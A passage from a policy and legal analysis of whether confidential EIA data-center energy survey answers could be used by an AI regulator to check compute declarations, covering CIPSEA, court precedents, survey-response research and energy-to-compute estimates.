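EIA does not have to accept anyone as an agent, and it would be sensible to refuse a person with enforcement duties. If the regulator began investigating the site a month after its employee had read the file, the regulator would struggle to show that something other than the file had prompted the investigation.

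### Consent when a licence is at stake

EIA may give an operator's survey answers to the regulator if the operator agrees and the head of the agency approves. The statute is unclear about whether the head of the agency is EIA's administrator or the Secretary of Energy. The distinction could matter if Congress placed an AI testing programme in the Department of Energy.

Consent would mostly help honest companies, because an operator that had declared only a third of its computing would refuse. But if every other operator agreed, the refusal would stand out, and CIPSEA would not stop the regulator from noticing it.

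A regulator with the power to license AI developers might try to make consent a condition of the licence. CIPSEA requires "informed consent" but does not define it or expressly require it to be free of pressure. On a literal reading, a company that understood the form it signed has consented, even if it would have lost the licence by refusing.

There are good arguments against that reading. Congress found in section 3571 that a pledge assures respondents that agencies will not use their answers against them "in any agency action". If the survey were mandatory and every licence required a waiver, the whole industry would lose that assurance. EIA would in effect be collecting data for regulation without the advance public notice that the law requires for such a collection. A court might therefore reject the waiver, and the head of the agency would have good reason not to approve the disclosure.

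The regulator could avoid this dispute by making the licence conditional on access to the site's meters and electricity bills. CIPSEA would not apply, because the figures would come directly from the company.

### Published totals

Anyone may use the totals that EIA publishes, including a regulator looking for false declarations. For example, a region might have 20 data centers, all used for AI, for which EIA publishes a total of 6,000 gigawatt-hours. If the declarations for those sites account for only 5,400, the regulator may lawfully conclude that 600 gigawatt-hours are unexplained, but it cannot tell whether the gap comes from one site or is spread across all 20. It could then use its own powers to demand meter readings from all of them. The comparison would be harder in a real region, because the survey would also count many sites that do no AI work.

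Totals become a problem when a region has very few large sites:

- With one site, the total is the site's answer, so EIA must withhold it.
- With two, each operator can subtract its own use from the total to find the other's. A regulator could do the same. If the total were 1,300 and the regulator had obtained a reading of 400 from the second site's meters, it would know that the first had reported 900.
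- With three, a total can still give one site away. If two small sites used 25 gigawatt-hours each, a total of 950 would exceed the large site's answer by less than 6 percent.

EIA can merge such a region with its neighbours or leave the figure out. It would need to take the same care with any special tables it produced for a regulator, because of the subtraction problem it had with its coal tables.

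If EIA published a revealing total by mistake, it would have broken its duty, but the regulator could probably still use the figure. CIPSEA's limits apply to the agency that collected the data and to its employees and agents.

### Researchers and a general model

The regulator might also want to know how much electricity a given amount of computing normally requires. Researchers could use the confidential survey answers to build a model of that relationship. CIPSEA's definition of statistical activities expressly includes developing models that support the description of groups.

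To encourage more research of this kind, Congress told statistical agencies in 2018 to expand secure access to their protected data and to create a common application process. Academic researchers, federal agencies, and state, local and tribal governments may apply. A state AI regulator, which cannot use official-use disclosure, could therefore apply to study the survey answers, but only to develop statistical evidence.

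EIA's February notice, *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2026), describes how researchers can get access to confidential records. Applicants must explain why they cannot answer their research question with public data. If EIA approves the project, the researchers' employer signs a data access agreement. The researchers then take EIA's CIPSEA training and sign a non-disclosure agreement in which they affirm that they are US citizens. After that, they become temporary EIA agents and work with the records at its headquarters in Washington. EIA expected about 20 people a year to complete this paperwork. Its first notice about the plan, in December 2025, drew no comments.

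Applicants can request only the records that EIA makes available, according to its page on an application portal hosted by the National Science Foundation (NSF). EIA might withhold the data-center file at first, and there will be no survey responses to study until companies file in 2027.

A finished model might predict that the declared computing should have taken between 250 and 350 gigawatt-hours. The regulator could compare that range with the 900 gigawatt-hours recorded by the company's meters. It would be using a general finding and a figure obtained under its own powers, not the company's survey answer. This seems lawful as long as the model does not reveal any respondent's data. EIA would have to check that before releasing the model, because one based on a few very large sites could reproduce a site's answer almost exactly.

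A company might object that its own survey answer helped produce the ratio used against it. The congressional finding about "any agency action" gives this objection some support, but it probably goes too far. Governments routinely use industry statistics to write and enforce rules, and a typical ratio of electricity to computing describes a group of companies rather than any one of them. EIA could reduce the concern by asking the researchers to test whether the result changes when they leave out any one company.

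Researchers may propose linking EIA's records to outside data, so a project might match survey answers with compute declarations site by site. The researchers would then see any mismatch, such as the 900 next to the 300, but they could not tell the regulator. False declarations would also distort any model that treated them as true.

### The company's own records

CIPSEA protects only the survey answer that EIA holds. A regulator with the legal power to demand company records may therefore ask a company for its meter readings, utility bills and internal energy reports, even if they contain the same number the company gave EIA.

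The main precedent is *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), in which the U.S. Supreme Court also had to decide whether a company could withhold its copy of a statistical form from a regulator. The FTC was investigating whether St. Regis had broken antitrust law by buying other companies. It ordered St. Regis to produce documents including its file copies of reports to the Census Bureau. The bureau had marked the form confidential and stated that nobody could use it "for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation". It had also told companies to keep a copy.

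The Census Bureau and the Commerce Department thought the copies were protected, but the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers disagreed. Even the Solicitor General, who represented the government in the case, concluded on balance that the company should not have to hand over the copies.

The Court ruled for the FTC by six votes to three. Justice Clark wrote that the Census Act restricted only the officials who received the reports, and that a promise on a form could not extend the statute. He also pointed out that the FTC could make the company supply the same facts from its records, so using the file copy only saved the FTC some work.

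Justice Black, dissenting, thought this made the promise nearly worthless. The Census Bureau does not tax, investigate or regulate anyone, so a promise not to use its data for those purposes makes sense only if it binds the agencies that do. He accused the majority of "picayunish haggling" over what the government had promised.

Congress took up the problem the following year. The House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962), the record of a hearing on several bills, shows that the administration wanted a narrow remedy. One bill would have protected retained copies of "information, reports, and other data". The Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, asked Congress to change those words to "census reports", so that the protection would cover the copy of the form but leave the underlying facts and other company records open to regulators. The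 Commerce Department asked for the same change.

The FTC opposed the bills. It said that in the previous three years it had sent well over 100 companies requests that they could meet with copies of their census reports, and had found none that objected. It also suggested that the Census Bureau could lend companies their old reports when they needed them. The reports would remain the bureau's property and could not be subpoenaed.

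Congress adopted the narrow protection. Under the Census Act as amended (section 9 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code), no other federal agency may require a company to hand over the copy it kept of a census report. The copy is immune from legal process, and nobody may use it as evidence without the company's consent.

CIPSEA has no such clause protecting file copies. It restricts use by the collecting agency's own people and disclosure by that agency, much like the rules the Court read literally in *St. Regis*. Congress had a forty-year-old model for such a clause when it passed CIPSEA in 2002, but did not use it. An AI regulator with adequate powers could therefore probably demand the operator's own copy of Form EIA-872.

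The operator would have a better argument than St. Regis did, because in CIPSEA Congress itself stated that agencies would not use pledged information against respondents. But that statement appears in the act's findings and purposes, and a court that followed *St. Regis* would give more weight to the operative rules. If the operator also owned a factory and had reported its energy use to the Census Bureau, the operator's copy of that form would probably be protected, even though its copy of the EIA form might not be.

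The survey copy could be valuable evidence. Meter readings would show that the site used 900 gigawatt-hours, while the copy would show that someone at the company knew this when it declared computing that would account for only 300. But demanding the copy would make EIA's pledge look worthless to respondents, as Black warned. A regulator that wanted to protect the survey would instead ask for internal energy reports, which could also prove what the company knew.

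### What a court could order

A regulator suing the operator might ask a judge to order EIA to produce the answer. The U.S. Supreme Court considered similar requests to the Census Bureau in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982). Denver and Essex County, New Jersey, believed that the 1980 census had missed some of their residents by counting occupied homes as vacant, and they wanted parts of the bureau's address lists to prove it. Essex County relied on the Freedom of Information Act, while Denver used discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence.

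The Court unanimously refused both. It held that the Census Act's confidentiality rules create a privilege, so the bureau may withhold the data however much a litigant needs them. Neither an oath of secrecy nor a purely statistical purpose was enough to give local officials access. The bureau had built the lists partly from commercial mailing lists, but the Court protected them because they also included what residents and neighbours had reported. EIA may build its list of data centers from a similar mixture of sources and survey answers, so that list might qualify for the same protection.

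*Baldrige* supports EIA's view that answers it collects under a confidentiality pledge are immune from legal process, even though CIPSEA does not mention subpoenas or discovery. The census rules on the bureau's own files did not mention discovery either, but the Court inferred the privilege from the ban on disclosure and the ban's purpose of encouraging people to answer. CIPSEA has a similar ban with a similar purpose.

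EIA has no discretion to release an operator's answer for enforcement without the operator's consent. A regulator's lawyer could argue that courts interpret privileges narrowly and that CIPSEA is more flexible than the Census Act because it allows disclosure for statistical work and, with consent, for other purposes. That distinction would probably fail in the worked case, where the operator has not consented.

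The privilege can also work against companies. The operator might want its rivals' survey answers, to show that other sites use just as much electricity for the same computing. In a 1958 antitrust case, according to a Chamber of Commerce statement in the 1962 hearing record, the government asked two steel companies for their copies of census reports, and the companies asked in return for the reports of other steel producers. The judge held that the government did not have to supply those other reports.

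### Congress and national security

CIPSEA preserves the power of Congress, its committees and its members to obtain data for a statistical purpose, including overseeing an agency's statistical work (U.S. Code). A committee could ask for the 900 figure to check whether EIA's survey was accurate, but CIPSEA does not entitle it to the figure to investigate the operator. CIPSEA also bars EIA from relying on the older energy law that would otherwise require the agency to give committees what they ask for.

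A committee might still issue a subpoena and argue that its investigative power comes from the Constitution. CIPSEA does not settle that dispute. Statisticians have resisted such demands before. Anderson and Seltzer repeat a colleague's story that when a committee chairman threatened to subpoena the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records on individual car manufacturers, Ethelbert Stewart, who ran the bureau in the 1920s, said he would burn them first.

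CIPSEA contains no exception for national security. If intelligence officials suspected that the site was secretly training a dangerous model, they could not get its survey answer from EIA unless the operator consented or a different statute allowed it. They could still use whatever powers they had to get the facts from the operator or its utility.

### Lifting the pledge afterwards

Congress could pass such a statute and apply it to answers companies had already given. The Court acknowledged in *Baldrige* that Congress can authorise the disclosure of census data, and later laws that are inconsistent with CIPSEA override it. Congress has allowed access to confidential statistical records at least twice.

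Congress first did this in March 1942, when it passed the Second War Powers Act. Section 1402 set aside the confidentiality rules of the Census Act and let the Secretary of Commerce give individual records to other agencies for use in conducting the war. It covered records the department already held. The provision lapsed in 1947. Anderson and Seltzer found that agencies seem to have used the business records mainly for war planning and procurement, and that businesses generally accepted this. Their acceptance is a poor guide to how AI companies would react, because a regulator would use the answers to bring cases against the companies that supplied them.

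The second was in October 2001, when Section 508 of the USA PATRIOT Act opened the survey records of the National Center for Education Statistics to terrorism investigations. The Attorney General or a senior deputy could ask a court to order the records' release, and the court had to agree if the government certified that specific facts gave reason to think they were relevant. The law covered identifiable information the center already held, so people who had answered its surveys under strict confidentiality rules lost part of their protection. The center now promises confidentiality "except as required by law".

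Both laws came before CIPSEA, but nothing in CIPSEA would prevent Congress from passing a third. An AI statute could open EIA survey answers to every enforcement official, as the wartime law opened the business records to any agency with a war-related use. Or it could require a court order in each case, as the 2001 law did. Courts are reluctant to assume that a new law applies to past events, so Congress would be wise to say explicitly that the statute covers earlier answers, including the 900 gigawatt-hours that the operator reported before the law changed.

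The operator could then ask for compensation. Under *Monsanto*, using a trade secret that the government explicitly promised to protect can amount to taking property. A single year's electricity total might not qualify as a trade secret. Even if it did, the usual remedy would be payment, so the regulator could still use the figure.

The government needs a statute to do this only because a statute now protects the answers. During the First World War, officials used individual answers to the 1910 census to find and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. President Taft had proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with army service, but the wartime administration argued that his proclamation did not have the force of law.

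### From the regulator to EIA

Information can move much more freely from a regulator to EIA than the other way. Under section 3581 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, an agency must, as far as practicable, give its data to a statistical agency that requests them to develop evidence, unless a statute clearly prohibits the sharing. Title 15 also gives EIA an older right to energy information that other federal agencies hold.

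EIA could therefore ask a federal AI regulator for the operator's declaration and any meter readings the regulator had collected. EIA could use them to find sites missing from the survey, correct errors or estimate how much electricity AI uses. The National Academies advise statistical agencies to consider whether such reuse needs the consent of whoever supplied the records. A regulator could address that by stating on its own form that EIA may receive a copy.

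Once EIA had the declaration, it would hold both the 300 and the 900, but it still could not tell the regulator that they conflicted. The regulator would keep the records it shared with EIA and could go on comparing the declaration with the meter readings in its own files.

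## Whether enforcement use would damage the statistics

The case for strictly separating statistics from enforcement depends partly on a prediction that companies will answer less often or less truthfully if regulators can use their survey answers against them. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction, mostly on households, and have found little sign that the wording of a confidentiality promise changes how many people respond. They have hardly tested whether a company with something to hide would misreport its figures, which is the greater danger in a mandatory survey of data centers.

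### What companies told EIA

In 2015 and again in 2016, EIA interviewed people who fill in its survey forms. Bournazian's *Survey Respondents' Perceptions on Data Confidentiality and Data Sharing* describes the first round. Researchers contacted 243 companies in the coal, electricity, gas, solar and petroleum industries, and 57 agreed to telephone interviews, which averaged less than 20 minutes. Two people coded the open-ended answers separately and then settled their differences. CIPSEA protected only one of the 11 surveys that these companies filed, and only in part. Most participants were therefore used to reporting without the CIPSEA pledge, some on the power-plant forms EIA-860 and EIA-923.

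Two-thirds of the respondents interviewed did not know that EIA has to share company-level data with other federal agencies, although this explanation took up half of the confidentiality text in EIA's survey instructions. When the interviewer raised the subject, 74 percent had no concerns. The other 26 percent mostly objected that they had provided the data for statistical purposes and other agencies would use it for something else. Some wanted EIA to notify them whenever it shared their answers, much as it had promised the oil companies in 1979.

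The participants worried more about competitors than about the government. When asked why they wanted confidentiality, 77 percent mentioned the need to stay competitive. More of them were concerned about EIA sharing data with university researchers (39 percent) than with federal agencies, although researchers are allowed to use the data only for statistics.

These results suggest that companies will tolerate official-use disclosure, but most of the companies had only just heard of the practice when they responded. A company that has never thought about prosecutors reading its form has no reason to change its answers, but it might reconsider after reading about a case against a competitor.

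The second round covered companies that did have the CIPSEA pledge. Bournazian (2019), in *Applying A Responsive Design Approach For Drafting A Pledge To Protect Information*, reports on EIA's interviews with 25 people, which were its part of a joint project with other statistical agencies. Srinivasan, the EIA official who signed the invitation letter, told companies that taking part was voluntary and would take less than an hour. The interviewers read the existing pledge to participants and asked them what it meant. They then tried two new versions, reversing the order for half of the participants.

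At the time, EIA promised that only its personnel and sworn agents would see the answers. When asked who could see them, 96 percent of respondents named EIA staff and 80 percent named EIA contractors. But 56 percent also named Energy Department staff, 24 percent named staff from other federal agencies, and 12 percent named the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Some of those who named the department may have been thinking of EIA employees, who also work for the department. Those who named the IRS either misunderstood the promise or did not believe it.

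Most participants also seemed to miss the main point of the pledge, the limit to statistical use. When asked what the pledge meant to them, 40 percent said EIA would not publish identifiable information, 32 percent mentioned penalties for failing to protect the data, 20 percent said nobody would have unauthorised access, and 8 percent (two people) mentioned statistical use. The percentages add up to 100, so the coders probably recorded one answer per person, and some of the others may have understood the limit without mentioning it first.

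The percentages are very rough because they come from only 25 people. Even if EIA had chosen them at random, the 8 percent would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from 1 to 26 percent, and the 56 percent with anything from 35 to 76. The participants were also volunteers telling EIA what they thought of it, so the most distrustful companies probably stayed away. The interviews can show that some experienced respondents misread the pledge, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

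Neither round measured whether anyone would report differently. The closest either came was a 2016 question about what would increase trust in EIA's ability to protect the data. Twelve of the 25 respondents wanted no action, ten wanted more explanation of safeguards and penalties, and one wanted to report less to EIA.

A public enforcement case would show every data-center operator that the confidentiality pledge had failed to protect a company's survey answers. Advocates of enforcement access could argue that breaking the pledge does little damage if few companies know what it says. That may be true of a regulator's first request, if the request doesn't become public.

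### Experiments on households

*Confidentiality assurances and response*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments on confidentiality promises, found no support for the idea that stronger assurances raise response in general. It did find a small but statistically significant effect when the questions were sensitive, and this effect held up when the analysis controlled for other factors.

In a 1996 study, Dillman, Singer and Clark mailed census forms to 30,000 households with different messages. Changing the confidentiality assurance did not significantly affect the response rate. Telling people that the law required a reply raised it significantly, even when the message appeared only on the envelope. This suggests that legal compulsion would raise the response rate of a mandatory EIA survey more than the confidentiality pledge would.

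*It's None of Their Damn Business* (Ruggles and Magnuson, 2023) cites experiments in which assurances of confidentiality made people more worried and less likely to respond. It concludes that there is little evidence that strong guarantees are essential. It also notes that the share of the population missed by the census shrank between 1930 and 2000, except in 1990, despite the wartime disclosures of individual records. But Ruggles and Magnuson's explanation partly supports separation. They argue that people have mainly feared the government itself, while census officials kept promising to protect them from outsiders. A promise that other parts of the government will not use the answers addresses that fear more directly.

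The best test of that fear is a 2019 Census Bureau experiment that did not involve a pledge. The Bureau sent trial census forms to 480,000 addresses, and half of the forms included a question about citizenship. Many people expected the question to discourage responses from immigrants, who might think the government would use their answers against them. According to the *2019 Census Test Report*, 51.5 percent of households that received the question responded, compared with 52.0 percent of those that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

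Brown and Heggeness (2024), in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, then linked the addresses to government records and found that the average masked a larger drop in response among some households. The drop was largest among households containing noncitizens ineligible for a Social Security number. Some households left people off the form, and others abandoned the online version. The average barely moved because the households with most to fear were a small part of the sample. If they made up 4 percent of households and their response rate fell by 12 points, the overall rate would fall by only about half a point.

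The same problem could go unnoticed in an EIA survey. If five of its roughly 1,400 respondents had made false compute declarations and refused to answer, the response rate would drop by less than 0.4 percentage points. EIA might conclude that enforcement use had done no harm, even though the survey had lost the answers a regulator most wanted. If those five sites were very large, the national total would also be less accurate.

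The citizenship research also gives reason to be cautious about what companies say they would do, including an industry group's claim that its members would stop cooperating. One earlier survey suggested that undocumented immigrants would be 55 percentage points less likely to take part in a census that included a citizenship question. The first analysis of the 2019 trial found no effect above 1.3 points in any type of neighbourhood it examined. The two studies covered different groups, but Brown and Heggeness note that people's stated intentions are a noisy guide to whether they respond.

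### Experiments on organisations

Businesses differ from households in how much of their information is already public and how far the law requires them to answer. Nichols and Willimack point out that regulators already make some business data public, and that public companies disclose a good deal on their websites. Small private firms, though, may have privacy concerns more like a family's.

There is little experimental evidence on organisations. *In an Era of Enhanced Cybersecurity* (2022) tested confidentiality pledges on 4,122 public school principals, following the 2015 law that also made EIA reword its pledge. One version named the Department of Homeland Security as the body monitoring federal computers, one referred to "Federal employees and contractors", and one only cited the law. Half of the pledges mentioned the penalties for disclosure. The researchers found no significant difference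 in response between any of the versions. But principals had little to fear from a cybersecurity analyst, so we can infer little from this result about how a company would respond when facing its own regulator.

*The effect of reassured anonymity and sponsor on mail survey response rate* (1996), an older mail experiment with a business audience, suggested that assuring respondents of their anonymity twice might increase response. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) found no difference in nonresponse when it tested revised pledge wording online, according to its *Note to Reviewer*, but the participants were workers from an online task marketplace who stood in for households. As part of its research on business respondents, BLS also planned a similar online experiment on whether a CIPSEA pledge affects what people report, but people recruited that way have no employer's figures to protect.

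These experiments varied the wording of a confidentiality promise or added a sensitive question, and counted replies. None put respondents at real risk of enforcement, so although they are reasonable evidence about small changes to a form, they are weak evidence about how respondents would react if their answers went to a regulator.

### How a company would answer a mandatory survey

A large company is unlikely to ignore a mandatory federal survey. Refusing would draw attention, and a company that had made a false declaration could conceal it more easily by returning the form than by not responding. It would more likely answer carefully, answer late, or go to court.

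The company could under-report without lying. It could use an estimate instead of a meter reading, choose the narrowest reasonable definition of an AI server, or leave out a building that had its own power supply for part of the year. Its lawyers would check that each choice was defensible. Ruggles and Magnuson describe an early version of this from the 1820 census of manufactures, when an official in Maine noted that manufacturers could not be persuaded to give more definite answers to two questions, perhaps because they feared higher taxes.

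Underreporting would harm the statistics more than an open refusal. If a site using 900 gigawatt-hours sends in nothing, EIA sees the gap and can estimate the figure from the site's size. If the site reports 810, EIA has no obvious reason to doubt it, and the total is 90 gigawatt-hours too low. If several companies underreported, their errors would add up, whereas ordinary mistakes tend to cancel out.

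Delay could cost an operator little. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the example site spends about $8,200 an hour on electricity, so the 2024 maximum penalty of $12,937 would equal about an hour and a half of electricity costs. EIA would have to impose the penalty repeatedly for it to matter.

Of the ways companies might respond, litigation has the clearest record. The oil companies that sued over Form EIA-28 lost, but the cryptocurrency industry sued and stopped EIA's 2024 survey, though that dispute was only partly about enforcement. A lawsuit can delay a survey for everyone, including companies that would have answered honestly.

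### Forms that already warn of enforcement

EIA's surveys provide the best evidence against strict separation. Bournazian's 2019 presentation reports response rates of 90 to 100 percent on most EIA surveys, while CIPSEA protects only about 20 percent of the data EIA collects. Most of the rest can be disclosed for official use, so EIA must be getting high response rates on many forms without promising to keep the answers from enforcement agencies. The electric power surveys have carried an explicit warning about such disclosure for years, and companies still file them.

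That is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies will not answer unless EIA promises to use their answers only for statistics. It fits the household evidence, in which requiring people to answer mattered more than reassuring them. It also fits what companies told EIA in 2015, since EIA can use exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to keep many answers from competitors even without that promise.

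More enforcement agencies may have access to those answers than section 12(f) alone would suggest. Bournazian notes in the 2016 paper that the Energy Independence and Security Act requires EIA to share company-level data with state governments under reasonable terms and conditions. A state AI regulator might therefore be able to obtain from EIA the answers that the pledge doesn't cover.

But a high response rate does not show that the answers are accurate. Power-plant data are probably quite accurate, for reasons unrelated to the warning. A plant that sells electricity has a buyer who meters it, and the grid operator keeps its own record. Large fossil-fuel plants also report their emissions to EPA. A plant owner who gave EIA a false figure would have to keep it consistent with all of these records.

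Generators also have less reason than data-center operators to distort their answers. Most have reported to regulators for decades, and a plant's annual output seldom proves that its owner broke a law. If a data-center operator had made a false compute declaration, an accurate survey answer would contradict it. The utility could confirm the site's total electricity use, but nobody outside the company would normally know how much of it went to AI servers.

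Data-center operators have also been poor respondents so far. In June 2026 Texas officials told legislators that fewer than a third of the data-center companies they had surveyed had replied (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*). The state's utility regulator, which had developed the questionnaire with the water agency, heard from 28 companies representing 92 facilities. The questionnaire asked about electricity demand and on-site power as well as water. Nobody has shown that fear of regulation kept the other companies from replying, and the response rate in EIA's 2021 pilot was little better. Still, the record of power plants may be too optimistic a guide to how data centers would respond.

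### Trust since 2025

Public trust that federal statistical agencies will keep data confidential has fallen since the administration began pressing agencies to share more data. The American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025) reports polls of about 1,100 adults each. Between June and September 2025, the share who agreed that people can trust statistical agencies to keep information about them confidential fell from 31 to 25 percent. Support for combining agencies' data to inform decisions, with strict confidentiality, fell from 60 to 51 percent. Both changes were statistically significant, but a fall in overall trust in federal statistics, from 57 to 52 percent, was not.

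Later polls show the same trend. Brookings' *Restoring trust in economic statistics* puts overall trust in the same series at 50 percent in February 2026. SSRS's *A discussion of American public opinion about the U.S. federal statistical system* reports that trust in a separate poll fell from 53 percent in June 2025 to 47 percent in March 2026. The March survey covered 1,030 adults, with a margin of error of three points (SSRS's *The Public’s Views on the Value of Federal Statistics* (2026)). USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) reports a drop from 18 to 11 percent between 2024 and 2026 on a broader question about information from federal agencies.

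Data sharing may have contributed to this, but the polls cannot separate its effect from those of other events. SSRS also notes that some statistical agencies lost 30 to 40 percent of their staff in 2025. The respondents were adults, not companies, and none of the polls measured whether people then answered surveys less honestly. Still, the polls suggest that EIA would be asking data centers to believe its pledge at a time when fewer people believe such promises.

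### A study that could decide it

EIA could start by using its own records to test whether the CIPSEA pledge improves reporting. It began using the pledge on some surveys in 2004 and left others without it. If the pledge helps, the surveys that gained it should have had fewer late forms, missing items and corrections afterwards than the others. The comparison would be imperfect because EIA did not choose the surveys at random, but it would be cheap and would use data from real companies. The 1991 Justice Department opinion would allow a similar comparison, if records from that period survive.

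In a stronger test, EIA would require every company in the data-center survey to answer, but randomly give half of them the CIPSEA pledge and the other half the warning on its power forms. It would then compare how many companies in each group replied, how late they were, how often they used estimates, and how far their reported purchases differed from their utilities' meter readings. CIPSEA would allow this comparison even for answers given under the pledge, because it tests the survey's methods.

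Response rates alone would not be enough. With 700 sites in each group and a normal response rate of 90 percent, the study could reliably detect a drop of about 4.5 percentage points. Among the 100 largest sites, split evenly, it could detect only a drop of about 17 points. The meter comparison would be more sensitive. If reported figures typically differed from the utility's by 10 percent in either direction, it could detect average under-reporting of about 6 percent among the same 100 sites. Assigning whole companies to one version would stop an operator from receiving both, but it would make all of these estimates less precise.

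The change to Form EIA-861 that 商傳媒 describes would help a little, because EIA could compare a utility's total sales to data centers with the sum of its customers' answers. EIA would need the utilities' billing records to check the answers site by site. It would also have to inspect meters inside a sample of buildings from both groups to check how companies divide electricity between AI and other work.

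Companies could fairly object to a lottery that exposed only half of them to enforcement. EIA could not avoid this objection by having regulators secretly agree to ignore the answers, because the warning would then be false. Also, no federal law yet requires the compute declarations that the answers might contradict, so companies in the second group would have little to fear in 2027. Even if they answered as accurately as the others, they might not do so once a regulator had brought its first case.

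## How much annual energy figures reveal about computing

If Congress removed the legal bar and gave a regulator every answer to EIA's data-center survey, the regulator could catch a company that had left most of its chips out of a declaration. The regulator would have much more trouble telling whether the company had understated the computation behind a particular model. A site's electricity use depends fairly directly on how many chips it runs, but the computation a company gets from each kilowatt-hour varies several-fold.

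### From electricity to operations

Suppose a site averages 100 megawatts over a year. It uses 876 gigawatt-hours, slightly less than the 900 in the earlier examples. Assume that it runs only H100s, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022 that draws up to 700 watts. An official could estimate its computing in four steps:

1. Subtract cooling and other building overhead. With a PUE of 1.15, about 87 of the 100 megawatts reach the computing equipment.
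2. Divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding servers and network. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a research group's guide to its public database of AI data centers, gives a factor of 1.74 for this, based on a newer Nvidia server. Each H100 then needs about 1.2 kilowatts, or 1.4 with the building's overhead, so the site has about 71,000 of them.
3. Multiply by the useful operations each chip performs per second. An H100 can do almost 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of the peak, each one does 4×10^14.
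4. Multiply by the 31.5 million seconds in a year. The site could perform about 9×10^26 operations.

The official starts with only the annual electricity total and has to find or assume the other figures, and the answer changes a good deal with those assumptions. Nvidia's later B200 draws up to 1.2 kilowatts and has a peak about two and a half times as high. As far as Epoch AI can tell, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak again. The table shows how much computing the same 876 gigawatt-hours could represent under different assumptions.

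| Chip | Number format | Share of peak speed | PUE | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 25% | 1.44 | 4.4×10^26 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 40% | 1.15 | 9×10^26 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 40% | 1.15 | 1.3×10^27 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 40% | 1.15 | 2.6×10^27 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 50% | 1.09 | 3.5×10^27 |

Both PUE figures come from Epoch AI's notes. The 1.44 is an industry average for large data centers, and the 1.09 is Google's average for 2025. The highest result is almost eight times the lowest. The number format and the share of peak speed each account for a factor of two, the newer chip for about 1.5, and the building's overhead for about 1.3. Chips newer than the B200 should widen the range.

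Researchers who estimate electricity use from equipment data have a similar problem. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) used equipment shipments to project that American data centers would consume 649 terawatt-hours in 2030. Assuming that AI servers were busier and drew more power while idle raised the projection by a fifth, to 782 terawatt-hours.

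These uncertainties affect the earlier example of a site that used 900 gigawatt-hours but declared computing that would account for only 400. The 400 figure depends on which chips and number format the regulator assumed. If the regulator assumed B200s working in 8-bit numbers, but the site really had H100s working in 16-bit numbers, the declared computing would have needed nearly 1,200 gigawatt-hours, and the site's use of 900 would not be evidence of hidden computing.

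### What an annual total could catch

An annual total is most useful for checking a declaration of hardware. If a company declared 20,000 H100s, they could account for at most about 310 gigawatt-hours a year, even running constantly at full power in a building with a PUE of 1.44. If the site used 876 gigawatt-hours, the regulator would have good grounds to ask the company to explain the other 570 or so. There might be an innocent explanation, such as another tenant or a hall of ordinary servers. The regulator would not need to know how efficiently the company used its chips, because a chip cannot draw much more than its rated power for long.

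The total can also rule out a large training run. Under the most efficient assumptions in the table, 10^26 operations take about 25 gigawatt-hours. A site that used less than that in a year could not have done the whole run.

Confirming that a run took place is much harder. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy the whole H100 site for 40 days and use about a ninth of its annual electricity. On B200s using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent of their peak speed, it would take two weeks. If the same chips would otherwise have been answering users' questions, the run might barely change the annual total.

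High electricity use is weak evidence of frontier training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing at roughly 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, including research and serving users as well as training.

The largest developers may also need less computing than regulators expected. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and called this bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute.

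Anthropic has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A training run of that size would use 2.5 to 20 gigawatt-hours under the assumptions in the table. Even the smallest sites in the survey could use almost 9 gigawatt-hours a year, so annual totals could rule out very few sites at the lower threshold.

Officials would also have to know which operations the company had counted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations although its chips performed 1.5×10^25. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and the developer may leave the repeats out of its count. The electricity total would include the energy used for them, so an honest declaration could look a third too low.

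### Late, shared and scattered

Because the survey would cover the previous year, operators would not report the energy used for a January 2027 training run until 2028. By then the developer might have released the model and trained its successor. The figure could still support an investigation, but it would come too late to prompt a safety test before release.

Many AI developers rent their computing, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret. An official might therefore not know that a site's energy total covered more than one developer.

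A developer can also spread a run across several sites. If it divided 10^26 operations equally among four sites like the H100 example, each would use about 24 gigawatt-hours for the run, less than 3 percent of its annual total. A regulator would have to add up the developer's electricity use at every site, including rented space, before it could check the declaration.

On-site power causes a simpler error. A site that bought 600 gigawatt-hours and generated another 276 with its own turbines would use 876, so an official who looked only at purchases would miss almost a third of its electricity use. The official would also need to subtract any power the site sold to the grid.

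### When an operator tries to hide computing

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but an operator could also hide work deliberately. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. The calculation uses only the total energy over a period, so the result also applies to a perfectly accurate annual figure.

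In one model, an inspector knows the total energy used and the work the operator declared, and checks whether that work could have used all of the energy. The operator can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the rest for hidden work.

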